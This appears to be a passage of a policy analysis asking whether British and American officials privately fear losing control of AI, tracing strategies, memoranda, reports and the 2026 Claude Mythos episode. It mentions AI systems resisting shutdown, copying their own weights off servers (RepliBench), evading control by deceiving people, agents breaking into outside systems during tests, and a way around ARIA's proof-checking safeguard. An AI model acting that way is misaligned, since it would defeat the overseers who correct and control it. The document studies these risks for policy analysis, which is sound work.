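Ord and his colleagues are better candidates. *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists the creation of an unaligned general AI among the extreme risks Britain should plan for. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord proposed to Parliament that eight government units each take responsibility for managing risks, with AI safety among the subjects, and that a deputy national security adviser oversee extreme risks. In June 2021 Ord and others published *Future Proof* through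 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. A columnist for UnHerd (2021) used the report to explain to general readers why an AI told to cure cancer might resist being switched off.

Three months later the government adopted similar language, and supporters of the report have claimed the strategy's passage on AGI as one of the report's successes. The timing is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it. Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then ran a Cambridge centre on existential risk, publicly praised the strategy and asked ministers to fund its promises in the next spending review, but they didn't claim to have written any of it.

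### Few people, and not hiding

These people made their case publicly, though some of their conversations with ministers were surely private, as most lobbying is. Cummings blogged about it, and Ord sent his proposals to a parliamentary committee, which published them.

According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee reported in 2018 that it had discussed superintelligent machines and believed the real risks were "far more mundane". Much like JASON, the committee considered the idea before rejecting it.

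The best evidence that only a few officials were worried is what the government did after 2021. In July 2022 it told regulators to concentrate on high risks "rather than hypothetical" ones. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, it published a white paper calling it "premature" to regulate the large models behind such chatbots. If a determined group inside the government had been using the strategy to prepare for further action, it had achieved very little eighteen months later.

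Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the government's new AI taskforce in June 2023. He reported that when he arrived, the department responsible for AI had one full-time researcher on frontier models. The prime minister probably would not have needed to rush to recruit experts from companies and universities if he already had a secret team of them, though an intelligence agency could have had such a group without the department's knowledge.

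### The year the government changed its mind

The taskforce began as a project to make Britain more competitive. In the spring of 2023 the government gave it £100 million to secure "sovereign capabilities" in large AI models and encourage their use. This funding reflects the government's awareness of AI's power. Its managers were to copy the way an earlier taskforce had bought Covid vaccines.

In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ritchie and colleagues report that they discussed how severe the existential risk was, and that the executives argued for Britain to lead an international summit. In the same month, the three executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Sunak announced the summit, turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Hogarth to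 lead it. Hogarth had signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and had written that people were "not powerless to slow down this race".

The government called regulation premature in March but was organising a world summit on AI safety by June. This is roughly what one would expect if ChatGPT, its more capable successor GPT-4 and some persuasive visitors changed Sunak's mind. It is harder to explain if the government had secretly been concerned about AI risk for years, since it would have had a plan ready and no reason to publish a white paper that pointed the other way. The UK Government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official committee's review of a job he took after leaving office, calls him the "driving force" behind the summit.

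Sceptics can also point to that later job. The companies had commercial reasons to want a friendly government to set the terms of debate, and Sunak had political reasons to want a role for Britain after Brexit. Both motives probably played a part, but neither required him to choose loss of control as a subject, and a summit on AI and jobs would have been easier to sell to voters.

Others made similar proposals in public. That June the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* recommended creating a national laboratory, Sentinel, to research and test safe AI, and having the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. In September the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations that governments had to understand AI and "contain its risks", according to UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*.

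The taskforce's advisory board, also announced that September, included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. After the government publicly named her to a board with Christiano, nobody could reasonably claim that she had never come across AI risk.

### What ministers said about extinction

In October 2023 the UK government published a paper for the summit, which concludes that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". It adds that many experts think such a threat is highly unlikely. City AM's *No10*, a newspaper report from that week, attributed the "highly unlikely" judgement to the government's own scientists, but they were reporting the view of many other experts and gave no probability themselves.

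"We can't rule it out" is a very weak claim, since it applies to many disasters. The paper is more informative about how a catastrophe could happen: AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them and avoid being switched off, among other things. Officials who could list those steps had understood the argument about loss of control.

A few days before the summit, Sunak said in a speech at the Royal Society that in unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. Matt Clifford, who led the preparations for the summit, later told a parliamentary committee that it had focused on safety because the technology was at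 a turning point.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-nine signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI might cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through intentional misuse or through unintended problems in keeping models under control and in line with what people want. Their main examples were cybersecurity and biotechnology.

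Signing is only modest evidence of belief for most signatories. It is stronger evidence for Britain, because its government had chosen the subject, invited China over the objections of some Conservative MPs, and staked the prime minister's reputation on the result. The participants also commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

At the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. Its mandate was to make sure that sudden progress in AI did not catch Britain, or humanity as a whole, off guard. The government had openly set up the kind of monitoring group that people suspect governments of hiding. The institute also tests models, unlike the six imaginary analysts described earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body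 to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one was running large tests as soon as it got access to Anthropic's model.

### Where the money goes

By 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom had worked at the leading AI companies. Only part of this spending is on loss of control, because much of the institute's work concerns whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. Other teams study how to keep control of AI systems. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power and extracting its own weights (the numbers learned in training) from a company's servers. Those skills matter mainly if the system might use them without permission.

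Britain also pays for research that is aimed more squarely at the problem. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state agency that backs speculative science and that Cummings had campaigned to create, announced a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. David Dalrymple, its director, wanted to make it possible to use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. The scheme works roughly like this:

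1. Researchers, with help from AI, build a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the system will act, for example an electricity grid.
2. People write down precisely which outcomes are unacceptable, such as a blackout, and how small their probability must be.
3. The AI system proposes a way to run the grid, together with a proof that, according to the model, the probability of a blackout stays below that limit.
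4. A much simpler program checks the proof, and nobody uses the proposal unless it passes.

Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the checker could be simple enough for people to understand. If the approach works, even a system with bad goals would have to produce a safe plan to get anything approved. The weak point is the model of the world that the proof relies on. A proof about voltages and power lines wouldn't cover a system that persuaded an engineer to give it a password, unless the model also included engineers. This makes the approach more promising for grids and factories than for an AI that talks to millions of people.

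In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. It began with about £15 million from the British government and partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and grew to about £27 million by early 2026. It is the British programme most clearly connected to loss of control, because it pays for work on alignment and on controlling systems that turn out to be misaligned.

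The sums are large for this field, though small next to what companies spend on making AI more capable. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the institute started with £100 million, far more than its American and European equivalents received.

### A new name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office the previous July, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and child abuse images. Many people who worry about AI saw this as a retreat.

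The new name probably had more to do with Washington. A former policy expert at the Heritage Foundation, who later worked for President Trump, had said that the term "AI safety" was "radioactive" in some conservative circles. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Britain wanted to match its ally's language and write that the institute's basic objectives did not change. RepliBench and the Alignment Project both came out after the renaming, which supports their account and means that the new name was a poor guide to the government's beliefs.

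### The missing bill

Legislation is a harder test of a government's concern about AI risk, because it takes more commitment than a warning. In 2023, while in opposition, Kyle called Sunak an "inaction man" for warning of grave dangers and then declining to regulate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the promise when it set out its first legislative programme.

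No bill followed. In office, Kyle spoke of showing "a sense of humility" towards companies that outspend the British state on innovation. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still saying that ministers might legislate if voluntary testing stopped giving enough protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, and for a single regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a legal commentary from that month, found no movement under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and noted that the government had also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models.

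Some MPs wanted to go much further, and one of them, Labour's Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It was drafted by ControlAI, a campaign group that also briefs legislators. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which describes loss of control in legal terms. It covers AI that could seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the human authorities responsible. The bill had no government support, and bills of this kind rarely become law without it.

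On 12 October, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems during tests, Narayan announced new measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that they would include amendments to a cybersecurity bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The official wording in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was more cautious, with the government only "examining stronger legal protections". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

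A second parliamentary committee, covering business and science, has since asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill. Its members want a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training and block the release of a model. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises their complaint that the institute has no statutory basis and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The institute's access to American models also depends on the US government. For a time in 2026 the Trump administration stopped testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new American models, and Narayan announced in his October speech that testing had resumed.

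The missing bill is hard to reconcile with a belief that catastrophe is likely and close, because a government that thought so would presumably risk some investment to prevent it. But nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China, so a strict British law might drive companies away from a fairly small market without changing what they build, and ministers badly wanted economic growth. A minister who put the chance of disaster at a few per cent could reasonably prefer testing models with the companies' consent to losing access to them. Most likely, British governments believe the risk is real, but not strongly enough to give up much to reduce it.

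### What could still be secret

Britain keeps some of its work on AI secret. The institute can't publish everything it learns about how a model might help someone make a pathogen, and the 2021 promise to involve the "national security apparatus" must have produced papers that outsiders haven't seen. Officials also developed scenarios in 2023 that they didn't publish until 2025, and the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* builds on them. The delay hid little, because the summit paper had already outlined five scenarios for 2030.

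The British government has said repeatedly since 2021 that it takes loss of control of AI seriously, and it has created a public institute to work on the problem. A few people at GCHQ may well be following it in classified memos too, and it would be slightly surprising if they weren't, since their director sat on the taskforce's board. A hidden group like this would add some detail, but the government's visible behaviour can be explained without one.

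A secret British programme to build advanced AI is much less plausible. Ritchie and colleagues write that Britain did not expect to match America or China in building models, and a department with one frontier researcher in 2023 was not secretly running a rival to OpenAI.

Some ministers and officials may privately be much more frightened than their speeches suggest. This is harder to rule out, because their caution about legislation would look the same either way. Internal papers might settle the question, and might also show who wrote the sentence about non-aligned AGI, but British government records normally stay closed for 20 years, so the drafts of the 2021 strategy should reach the National Archives in the early 2040s.

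## The Biden White House and its classified work on AI

In October 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), which gave the defence and intelligence agencies dozens of public orders about AI and mentioned a classified annex on "additional sensitive national security issues". People who suspect hidden government work on AI can therefore point to a document whose existence the president confirmed.

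### What the public text orders

Most of the memorandum is about getting powerful AI into government before rivals do. It told agencies to speed up visas for foreign AI experts, plan computing centres with AI in mind, protect AI companies from spies and buy frontier models faster. Officials justified this to reporters the evening before its release, in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), by saying that a rival such as China might surprise the United States if agencies didn't adopt AI.

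A long subsection on safety made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI companies and required it to test frontier models before release if the companies agreed. Within 180 days, the institute had to test whether at least two models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models able to do these things. The institute and its British counterpart had published tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model by the end of the year.

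Other agencies were to run classified tests, and the subjects they were given are revealing.

| Risk | Who tests in the open | Who tests in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | Energy Department, with help from Homeland Security |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
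| "System autonomy" | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

Almost all the classified tests described in the public text are about misuse. The White House assigned testing for "system autonomy", the item closest to loss of control, to a small civilian institute that published its results. That would be an odd choice if loss of control had been its most sensitive worry, although the annex could also have required secret autonomy tests.

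The memorandum never mentions AGI or superintelligence, but its definition of AI safety covers "unintended behavior". It borrows other definitions from Biden's executive order of October 2023. One of that order's criteria for a potentially dangerous model was the ability to evade human control by deceiving people, so its drafters knew of this risk. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that at Camp David the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and had come away with more to worry about.

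### What the annex proves

Biden required the heads of several departments to report every year on what they had done about their tasks, including any in the classified annex, so we can safely conclude that the government used the annex to order secret work on AI. It's less clear whether anyone finished that work, because the first reports were due in July 2025, six months after Biden left office.

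The memorandum gives one example of what the annex covers, countering adversaries' use of AI. On the press call, an official said that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". That description is probably true. Officials had reason to describe a secret document blandly, but people in several agencies would have known if the description was false, and the speaker could have declined to comment. However, "primarily" leaves room for other subjects, and a section on adversaries could discuss a Chinese system that its makers couldn't control.

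In June 2026, the Trump White House rescinded Biden's memorandum and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which criticized earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and ordered a new classified annex within 90 days. The existence of such an annex is almost no evidence either way about whether a government fears losing control of AI, because two administrations that disagreed sharply about AI regulation both wanted one, and national security directives often have classified parts, whatever their subject.

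Trump's public text asks for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", and tells agencies to prioritize research on both. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed, which would cover a machine that resists correction. But the same paragraph says no company or enemy should be able to switch off or secretly alter an AI system that soldiers depend on. The drafters seem to have worried at least as much about a supplier taking control as about the machine doing so.

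### Buchanan's lines on a graph

Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI under Biden, discussed this at length after leaving office, in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein for The New York Times headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein began by saying that people from AI laboratories and government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive.

Buchanan did not love the term AGI, but he thought it would fit the extraordinarily capable systems he expected within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* adds that he had been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take the possibility more seriously, which he would hardly have done if he wanted to hide his expectations. In the interview excerpt that opens the LessWrong thread *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he describes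 the administration as "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it had left.

He argued that AGI would arrive early by extrapolating from trends, which anyone outside government could also do. He didn't claim to have seen a secret system. He pointed out that AI was the first revolutionary technology in a long time that the Pentagon had not largely funded, so the government depended on companies to learn what was possible. If he was being candid, this is evidence against a secret American programme more advanced than the companies' work, or at least one that he knew about as the president's AI adviser.

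Most of the conversation was about China, hacking, surveillance and jobs, and much less of it was about whether people could control such systems. Buchanan presented safety largely as an aid to progress, comparing it to the brakes and signals that let railways run faster trains. Officials on the 2024 press call had similarly argued that clear prohibitions would speed up adoption because agencies would know what they were allowed to do. People who feared losing control of a machine wouldn't normally talk about it this way, though someone can sincerely hold this view and also have that fear.

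Klein was frustrated that the administration had said perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, yet almost everything it asked of companies was voluntary. Buchanan answered that officials should understand what a measure will do before they impose it. He saw no contradiction in expecting AGI soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. The exception was the restriction on exporting advanced chips to China, which he thought was worth having in almost any future because it gained time.

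The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AGI forecasts, agreed in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that AGI would matter enormously but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent. That dispute is about whether the White House was right, and it doesn't affect what Buchanan believed.

### Would a government that believed this have acted?

The first reply on LessWrong, mentioned above, said that a government that understood the risk would have nationalised or banned the work. The commenter was "very skeptical" that AGI was close, but argued that any reasonable person should give superintelligence at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, and that this was enough to justify drastic action.

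This argument has a gap. Nationalising the laboratories and banning their work are nearly opposite policies, since nationalised laboratories would probably continue the research. An official who accepted the 10% but couldn't tell which policy would make things better might do neither, and Buchanan described roughly that position.

But his defence doesn't explain why the same administration acted boldly without a complete plan when the danger was China. Its chip restrictions cost American companies sales and angered China, a nuclear power, yet it asked only for voluntary tests to address loss of control over AI. Officials may have thought stronger measures wouldn't help, though the simpler explanation is that they were more convinced of the danger from China.

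The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a less flattering explanation. It argues that talk of a race to AGI has given both the Biden and the Trump administrations an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people's lives, while they help American companies get ahead. If that is right, an official's inaction doesn't show that their confident talk of AGI was insincere, because the talk can itself be a reason not to act.

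Another person in the thread thought the question was badly put because "the government" was too large and incoherent to know anything more complicated than a few headlines. Some individuals, teams and perhaps whole agencies surely understood AGI, they said, while others wouldn't know where to begin. Someone objected that a government does know a thing once it focuses on it, and compared that focus to the Eye of Sauron. The reply was that the Eye had looked straight at the Fellowship of the Ring and still never guessed that they meant to destroy the ring instead of using it.

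The Eye was watching closely and still missed the particular danger, like the hypothetical deputy defence minister who spent heavily on AI. The same commenter gave more ordinary examples, such as the 1976 federal standards for mobile homes, which the commenter thought were well intended but ruined a promising kind of cheap housing.

A third commenter noted that the new administration was deliberately breaking continuity with the old one, so whatever Buchanan's colleagues had understood might have been lost in the January 2025 transition. Political appointees like Buchanan had left, though most career officials at the NSA or the Energy Department would have stayed.

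### Sullivan's last week

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had access to far more secrets than Buchanan. On 13 January 2025, at one of the administration's final press briefings, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to American security. He said China or Russia would be easy answers but chose the speed and scale of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

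A few days later he phoned two journalists with what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called a "catastrophic" warning. He said that, unlike atomic weapons, space travel or the internet, AI was developing outside government and the security clearance system. If America mishandled it, the results could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative". The dangers he listed were many more people having lethal weapons, job losses and widespread misinformation.

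None of these is loss of control. The article comes closest in a line about unleashing something with unforeseen capabilities, which is the journalists' summary of Sullivan's views. He told them that he was "not an AI doomer" but that people had to manage the risks. He had three days left in office and little to gain from sounding calm, so this is fairly good evidence that he feared AI's power and misuse more than loss of control.

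Sullivan said some of the smartest people he knew were working out what relationship the government should have with AI companies, and that the answer might be more ambitious than regulation or financial support. Evidently some people were thinking about this privately, which might encourage believers in a hidden programme. But if the relationship was still undecided, Sullivan probably did not know of a secret arrangement already in place.

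Axios also reported what Biden's senior officials said in background conversations, which journalists may report without naming the speakers. The officials mentioned ethics, misinformation and jobs, but were unusually blunt that every move was meant to stop China from winning. This is some evidence against the suspicion that officials are secretly frightened of AI, because they spoke more freely here than in public and expressed fear of China. Still, an official embarrassed by the subject of rogue AI might avoid it with a reporter too.

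Sullivan has kept returning to the subject. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalled that Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement limits what leaders delegate to machines, but it would not stop a machine from taking a power nobody had given it.

### The State Department pays for a warning

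The strongest official-looking statement about loss of control from these years came from a contractor, Gladstone AI, a small firm run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. The State Department commissioned the firm to study the risks of advanced AI in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, under a $250,000 contract. The researchers spoke to more than 200 people, including government employees, outside experts and staff of the leading AI companies, and the study came out in March 2024.

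It named two main dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control, and said that in the worst case advanced AI could pose an extinction-level threat to humanity. It proposed that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, with a new federal agency setting the limit. It also proposed that the government consider banning the publication of the most powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty.

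The report's first page said that its contents did not reflect the views of the State Department or the American government, though news stories tended to describe it as a government report. Such disclaimers are routine, so this one doesn't show that officials rejected the findings, but it means nobody can attribute the findings to them.

The date of the contract is better evidence of official awareness than the conclusions are, because somebody in the department must have begun arranging it before ChatGPT drew ministers' attention to AI. But $250,000 is very little to spend on a question about human extinction, and hiring outsiders is slight evidence against the existence of a secret team of experts, as it was with JASON. The administration never proposed the cap on computing power.

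### A superintelligence project on paper

A year later the Harris brothers published *America's Superintelligence Project*, on how the government might run a national effort to build superintelligence. They interviewed over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and visited data centres with some of the latter to look for weaknesses. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices.

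*America's Superintelligence Project* treats loss of control as one of the main obstacles, and warns in a footnote that controlling superintelligence may be impossible. The concern is partly military. The project would aim to give America AI-powered ways of blocking its enemies, and these would be useless if they behaved unpredictably or carried out orders with disastrous side effects. The brothers wanted the project to keep checking how well its control methods worked, but to balance this against the need for speed.

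Their interviews suggest that the US government knew little about the AI labs' work. A former AI researcher told them that "the government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs" and that companies tried to suppress contact between their staff and officials. The brothers concluded that China's government, which is free to spy on American companies, might at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government did.

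That is hard to reconcile with the theory that the companies were already a front for a secret state programme. But the sources are anonymous, and a firm that works on AI and national security benefits when officials feel ignorant and exposed. The claim also seems a little overstated, since by then the AI Safety Institute had tested models from two leading companies before release. A test shortly before release doesn't show what a laboratory was trying out six months earlier, though, so the researcher could still have been mostly right.

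The published version has passages blacked out, and the brothers randomised the length of the gaps so that nobody could guess the missing words. Some of the redactions are in the paragraph about AI-powered ways of blocking enemies. The report is private and anyone can download it, but readers again cannot tell whether the withheld material matters.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress recommended, above all else, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted Congress to fund the program through long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Critics complained that the report offered little evidence that China was racing to acquire AGI.

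People sometimes treat the recommendation as evidence that no such programme existed, since there would be no point in publicly asking for something the government already had. The strength of this inference depends on whether the commissioners would have known about such a programme.

The commission's 12 members, whom congressional leaders appoint, do see secrets. The law that created the commission requires them to hold security clearances and requires the annual report to have a classified version. But a clearance lets people see only the secrets they need for their work. The commission studies China, so it would be much more likely to hear about a Chinese AGI programme than an American one. The defence secretary can also restrict the most sensitive military programmes so tightly that only eight members of Congress hear about them. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste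 in the war effort, asked about a vast plutonium plant in Washington state, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman got a full account only after he became president.

The commissioners' recommendation is weak evidence against a secret programme. Suppose they would never have called for a programme they knew existed, but one they didn't know about would not have changed how likely they were to call for one. If q is the chance that they would have known about an existing programme, the likelihood ratio is 1 − q. With q at 20%, the ratio is 0.8, which lowers a prior estimate of 5% for a secret programme to about 4%. With q at 50%, the estimate falls to about 2.6%. The evidence is weaker still if commissioners who knew might have called for a programme anyway, to win public money for the existing one or to give it cover.

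Congress has not openly funded the project. The most similar public program is probably the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to apply AI to science that Trump launched in November 2025. The White House has since told the department to use it for national security work as well.

The commission's wording is about racing to AGI, not about keeping control of it. Hastings-Woodhouse lists what a project would need if its managers also feared losing control of the AGI. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, training would stop at set points until someone made a positive case that it was safe to continue, and a board of experts could block training of the next model. The leaders would also have to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they found it couldn't be done safely. Provisions like these would be worth looking for if papers from a hidden American project ever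 come out.

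## Washington's response to Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Over the next eight months, American officials reacted to it and to later models in published documents, closed briefings and speeches. One briefing soon became public, so outsiders can compare a little of what officials said in private with what they published.

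### What the agencies published in March

A few weeks before Mythos appeared, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified list of dangers that Congress requires every year. It begins with drug cartels, migration and terrorism, and covers AI in about a page. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary by the research group BISI, describes this edition as the first with a separate section on technology.

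The agencies wrote that it was essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". They didn't explain how humans might lose control, and their next point was the advantage of leading the world in AI. They returned to the subject of control once, after listing military and intelligence uses of AI such as choosing targets, designing weapons and making vehicles more autonomous. They wrote that careful engineering would have to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deployed AI widely for these purposes.

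Either remark could refer to a system that resists correction, but the second could just as easily refer to a drone that fires at the wrong people, which is how the Pentagon has usually understood the problem. When the White House issued its new security memorandum that June, it also told the Pentagon to update its rules on autonomy in weapons and review them every year, so that AI systems would respect the chain of command. An official could have written both remarks in the assessment whether they were very worried about the alignment problem or had never heard of it. The British government's 2023 paper was much better evidence of awareness because it described how a catastrophe might happen.

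Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. She noted in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026) that the heads of the CIA and the NSA were with her. Three months later Mark Warner, the committee's vice-chairman, repeated something much more alarming he had heard from the NSA.

### What the NSA told a senator

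Anthropic had judged Mythos too sensitive for wide release. It gave selected organisations access to the model under Project Glasswing, which IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) describes as a restricted programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. American intelligence agencies tested Mythos on their own systems.

On 11 June, at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, Warner argued that the government should require companies to have their most advanced models tested before release. He said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), published in the Winnipeg Free Press, he attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who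 heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

The Economist quoted the remark, and people on social media misrepresented it as confirmation by the NSA that it had been breached. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that no outsider had got in. Government testers, who attack their own side's systems to find weak points, had used Mythos as a tool. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said Warner's words shouldn't be taken literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

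On 23 June an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* points out that, according to the official, the model found them within hours but did not necessarily break into the systems. The NSA declined to comment.

More than 100 security experts also told the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to understate the danger, because they were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models. Britain's AI Security Institute had no such reason, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the institute found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. Both judgements could be true if other new models were nearly as good. What happened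 on the classified networks remains unclear, but few people seriously disputed that the model was powerful.

The private briefing in which Rudd, the head of the NSA, alarmed a senator was about AI's power and misuse, not about machines escaping human control. People had asked Mythos to find weaknesses in the networks, and no public account suggests that it disobeyed them.

### How long the briefing stayed private

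If the NSA ran its test after the April release, the public learned of it within about ten weeks. Grimes's leak model, described earlier, makes such early exposure unlikely. Even if 5,000 people had known about the test, the chance of exposure in ten weeks would be only 0.4% using the value of p from PRISM, and 13% using the value from the FBI case.

A senator is an unusual insider, though. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, and the secret was a good argument for the law Warner wanted. Secrets that agencies share with legislators probably come out faster than ones they keep to themselves. But nobody can count the briefings that senators have kept secret, so one quick leak doesn't show that most briefings leak quickly.

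The public also heard an unreliable account of the test. Rudd described it to Warner, who summarised it in a sentence that journalists quoted without its context. A more careful account, from an anonymous official, appeared 12 days later. An outsider who hears of a secret AI briefing will therefore probably understand its general subject but get the details wrong.

There had been a small public clue before Warner spoke. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the responsible committee 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of "National Security Systems", a legal category that includes classified networks. Governments regularly order better cyber defences, so without Warner's remark the order was very weak evidence that something had recently gone badly in a test.

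### Two models withdrawn

The same order asked but did not require AI companies to let the government examine new models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the government would have 30 days to look at a model before the company gave it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Ten days later the administration moved from requests to an order. Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of the newer and more advanced Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the government used export-control powers to order the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could comply only by cutting off every customer, and said the government's concern about a potential security issue did not justify this. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares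 cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an AFP report, calls this the first time a government had forced the withdrawal of a frontier model.

Allied governments lost access overnight. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* lists Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand among them, although they could still use the version from April. Helen Toner of Georgetown University doubted that the ban could last, because an AI company can hardly do research if it must keep its models from foreign nationals. Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI's cyber division, said hackers were already buying American identities to get into restricted models.

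The government partly lifted the order on 26 June, when a restricted group of American partners regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 was still offline at the end of the month. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to very few customers on 26 June, and for the first time let the government approve each one.

Officials explained very little, but a ban on foreign users suggests they feared a hostile state using the model for cyberattacks more than they feared the model resisting its owners. The model could resist its owners just as well with only American users. The order also barred Britain's AI Security Institute, which probably had more experience of testing for such behaviour than any other government body.

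Some people saw the order as part of an existing dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared the company a threat to its supply chain after it asked for extra safeguards on military use of its models. That may have made officials more willing to act against Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, which was not in the same dispute, agreed to let the government approve its customers.

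The order is also evidence about whether a government that believed in a danger would act on it. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, had argued that officials shouldn't impose measures on companies until they understood the effects. In June 2026 officials acted within three days of a model's release, with little explanation and apparently without warning their allies. They can evidently move quickly when they fear a foreign enemy, which makes it slightly more telling that they took no comparable step over loss of control. But an order they could reverse in two weeks was a much easier step for them than a lasting limit on training would have been.

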